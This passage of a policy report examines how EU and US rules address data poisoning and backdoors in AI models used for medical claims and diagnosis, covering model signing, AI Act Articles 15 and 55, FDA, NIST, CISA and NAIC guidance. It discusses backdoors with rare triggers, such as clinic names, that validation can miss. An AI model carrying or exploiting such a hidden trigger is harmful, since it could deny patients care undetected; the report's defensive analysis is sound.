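Even a perfect proof would show only which data the developer used, but it would make inspecting that data more valuable. An auditor who checked the summaries against their source notes could be certain that this was the data used to train the model, not a cleaned-up copy.

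### Cost and adoption

Signing a model takes little computing time, and the OpenSSF tools for it are free. A model with 70 billion parameters typically takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can check it in less than two and a half minutes. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tools, released in April 2025. Guarding the private keys, deciding whose signatures to accept, and keeping records for every version of every dataset take more effort.

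Companies that publish models are the first to adopt the OMS standard. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says NVIDIA is adopting it for its model catalogue. Signatures protect only the customers who check them, and a hospital that buys a finished product may never see the model files inside it. Buyers can realistically demand signed weights from vendors in 2026. A signed training record is a more ambitious demand, and mathematically proving what data a large language model was trained on is still a research problem.

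### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "providers", mainly the companies that place high-risk AI systems on the market. Under its cybersecurity rule, *Article 15* (European Commission), providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. The article prescribes no particular test, so technical standards, which are late, will probably determine what providers do in practice.

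The Act's wording fits outside hackers better than insiders. The general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties", but a data supplier under contract is authorised to add examples, and an employee is not a third party. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so a regulator could still apply it to suppliers and employees. Article 10 also helps by requiring providers to document the origin of their training data and keep the data as free of errors as possible.

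Whether Article 15 covers a model depends on how the model is used. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product. EU law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A vendor that markets a summariser purely as a paperwork tool may avoid both Article 15 and device law.

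Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk those systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Deciding whether a policy covers an MRI scan is neither, so a private insurer's claims summariser is probably not high-risk. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including health care. A provider could still argue that a summariser only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Such systems can be exempt unless they profile people.

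Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation leaves unclear whether another round of fine-tuning counts as such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

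The regulation also lets providers satisfy parts of Article 15 through other laws. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, so that providers can skip the overlapping duties. Systems that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. That law excludes medical devices but could apply to an insurer's pricing software.

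Article 15 of the AI Act may soon stop applying directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the proposal would also move devices to the Act's Section B, a list of products that the Act regulates only lightly and to which Article 15 does not directly apply. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write tailored rules for AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with national governments would follow.

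Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect their models against cyberattacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. The testing under Article 55 targets large-scale risks to society, so a developer could do it thoroughly and still miss a backdoor that affects one clinic. It also takes place before a hospital's vendor fine-tunes the model on someone else's data.

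### Rules and guidance in the United States

No US federal law matches Article 15. The nearest is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied since March 2023 to medical devices that can connect to the internet. Their makers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials, which lists software components, and a plan for handling security flaws. The section does not mention training data.

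The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists data poisoning as a threat that device makers should consider. FDA guidance only makes recommendations, and a maker may comply with medical device law in another way. Software that only processes claims is not a medical device, so neither that law nor the guidance applies to it.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and describes defences and their limits. A hospital can use its terms in a contract, but following it is voluntary. *AI Data Security*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published in May 2025, is also voluntary. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it is meant for federal agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure.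 The guidance advises them to verify where data comes from as they collect it, control its quality, and use hashes and digital signatures for datasets.

US states regulate most insurers. In December 2023 the state regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin that says insurers should have a written programme for managing AI, including checks on the source and quality of their data. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had issued their own rules or guidance (NAIC, 2026). The other 22 states had done neither.

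Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight* reports that the committee's chair called the bulletin "interpretive", meaning that it explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and is not itself a regulation. That law binds insurers and forbids unfair handling of claims, whatever software they use. Kennedys' *Understanding the NAIC Model AI Bulletin* adds that regulators investigating an insurer may demand its records on how it developed and controls its AI.

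The bulletin does not call for testing for poisoning. It is also weak on suppliers, because insurers need to audit them only where a contract gives the insurer that right, according to Carlton Fields. Some large payers are not covered at all. Traditional Medicare, where the WISeR pilot operates, is a federal programme, and federal law exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from most state insurance rules.

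| Rule or guidance | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | Does it require a test for poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | providers of high-risk systems | measures "where appropriate", no set test |
| AI Act, Article 55 | yes, since August 2025 | developers of the most powerful models | adversarial testing, not specifically for poisoning |
| Section 524B | yes, since March 2023 | makers of connected medical devices | no |
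| FDA draft guidance on AI | no | makers of AI medical devices | no, but it names the threat |
| NIST taxonomy | no | anyone | no |
| CISA-led guidance | no | agencies and companies | no, it recommends data checks |
| NAIC bulletin | only through the insurance law it interprets | insurers in states that adopted it | no |

### Are these duties enough?

Defenders of the present rules can argue that a compulsory test would be premature. Every detector so far misses some kinds of trigger, and a test written into law in 2026 could soon become useless even though vendors still passed it. A general duty like the one in Article 15 can become stricter as methods improve. The laws on medical devices and insurance claims also apply whatever the cause of an error, so a wrongly denied patient need not prove that anyone poisoned the model. Compulsory testing would also cost money, and its benefit is speculative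 because nobody has documented a poisoning attack on a hospital or insurer.

The medical device industry also argues that separate rules for AI would repeat those it already follows. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association says that a separate procedure for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check".

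That argument holds for ordinary errors but is weak for backdoors, because a validation study and monitoring after sale can both easily miss a rare trigger. Abtahi and colleagues object that clinical validation and regulatory approval rarely require testing against deliberate attacks. They want stronger governance requirements and more interpretable models whose robustness a regulator could verify.

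The gap in legal duties is widest for software used to decide claims. A diagnostic device is subject to outside assessment in Europe and FDA oversight in the US. A private insurer's summariser can lead to a denied scan without being a medical device in either place or, probably, a high-risk system under the AI Act. In the just under half of US states that have adopted the NAIC bulletin, the insurer should have a written AI programme, but the programme need not include testing for tampering.

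Regulators could narrow this gap without waiting for a reliable backdoor detector. They could require vendors to keep signed manifests of their training data, and require insurers to run simple tests such as swapping clinic names in otherwise identical notes. Insurers and hospitals can already write both requirements into their contracts, along with the right to audit a supplier's data.
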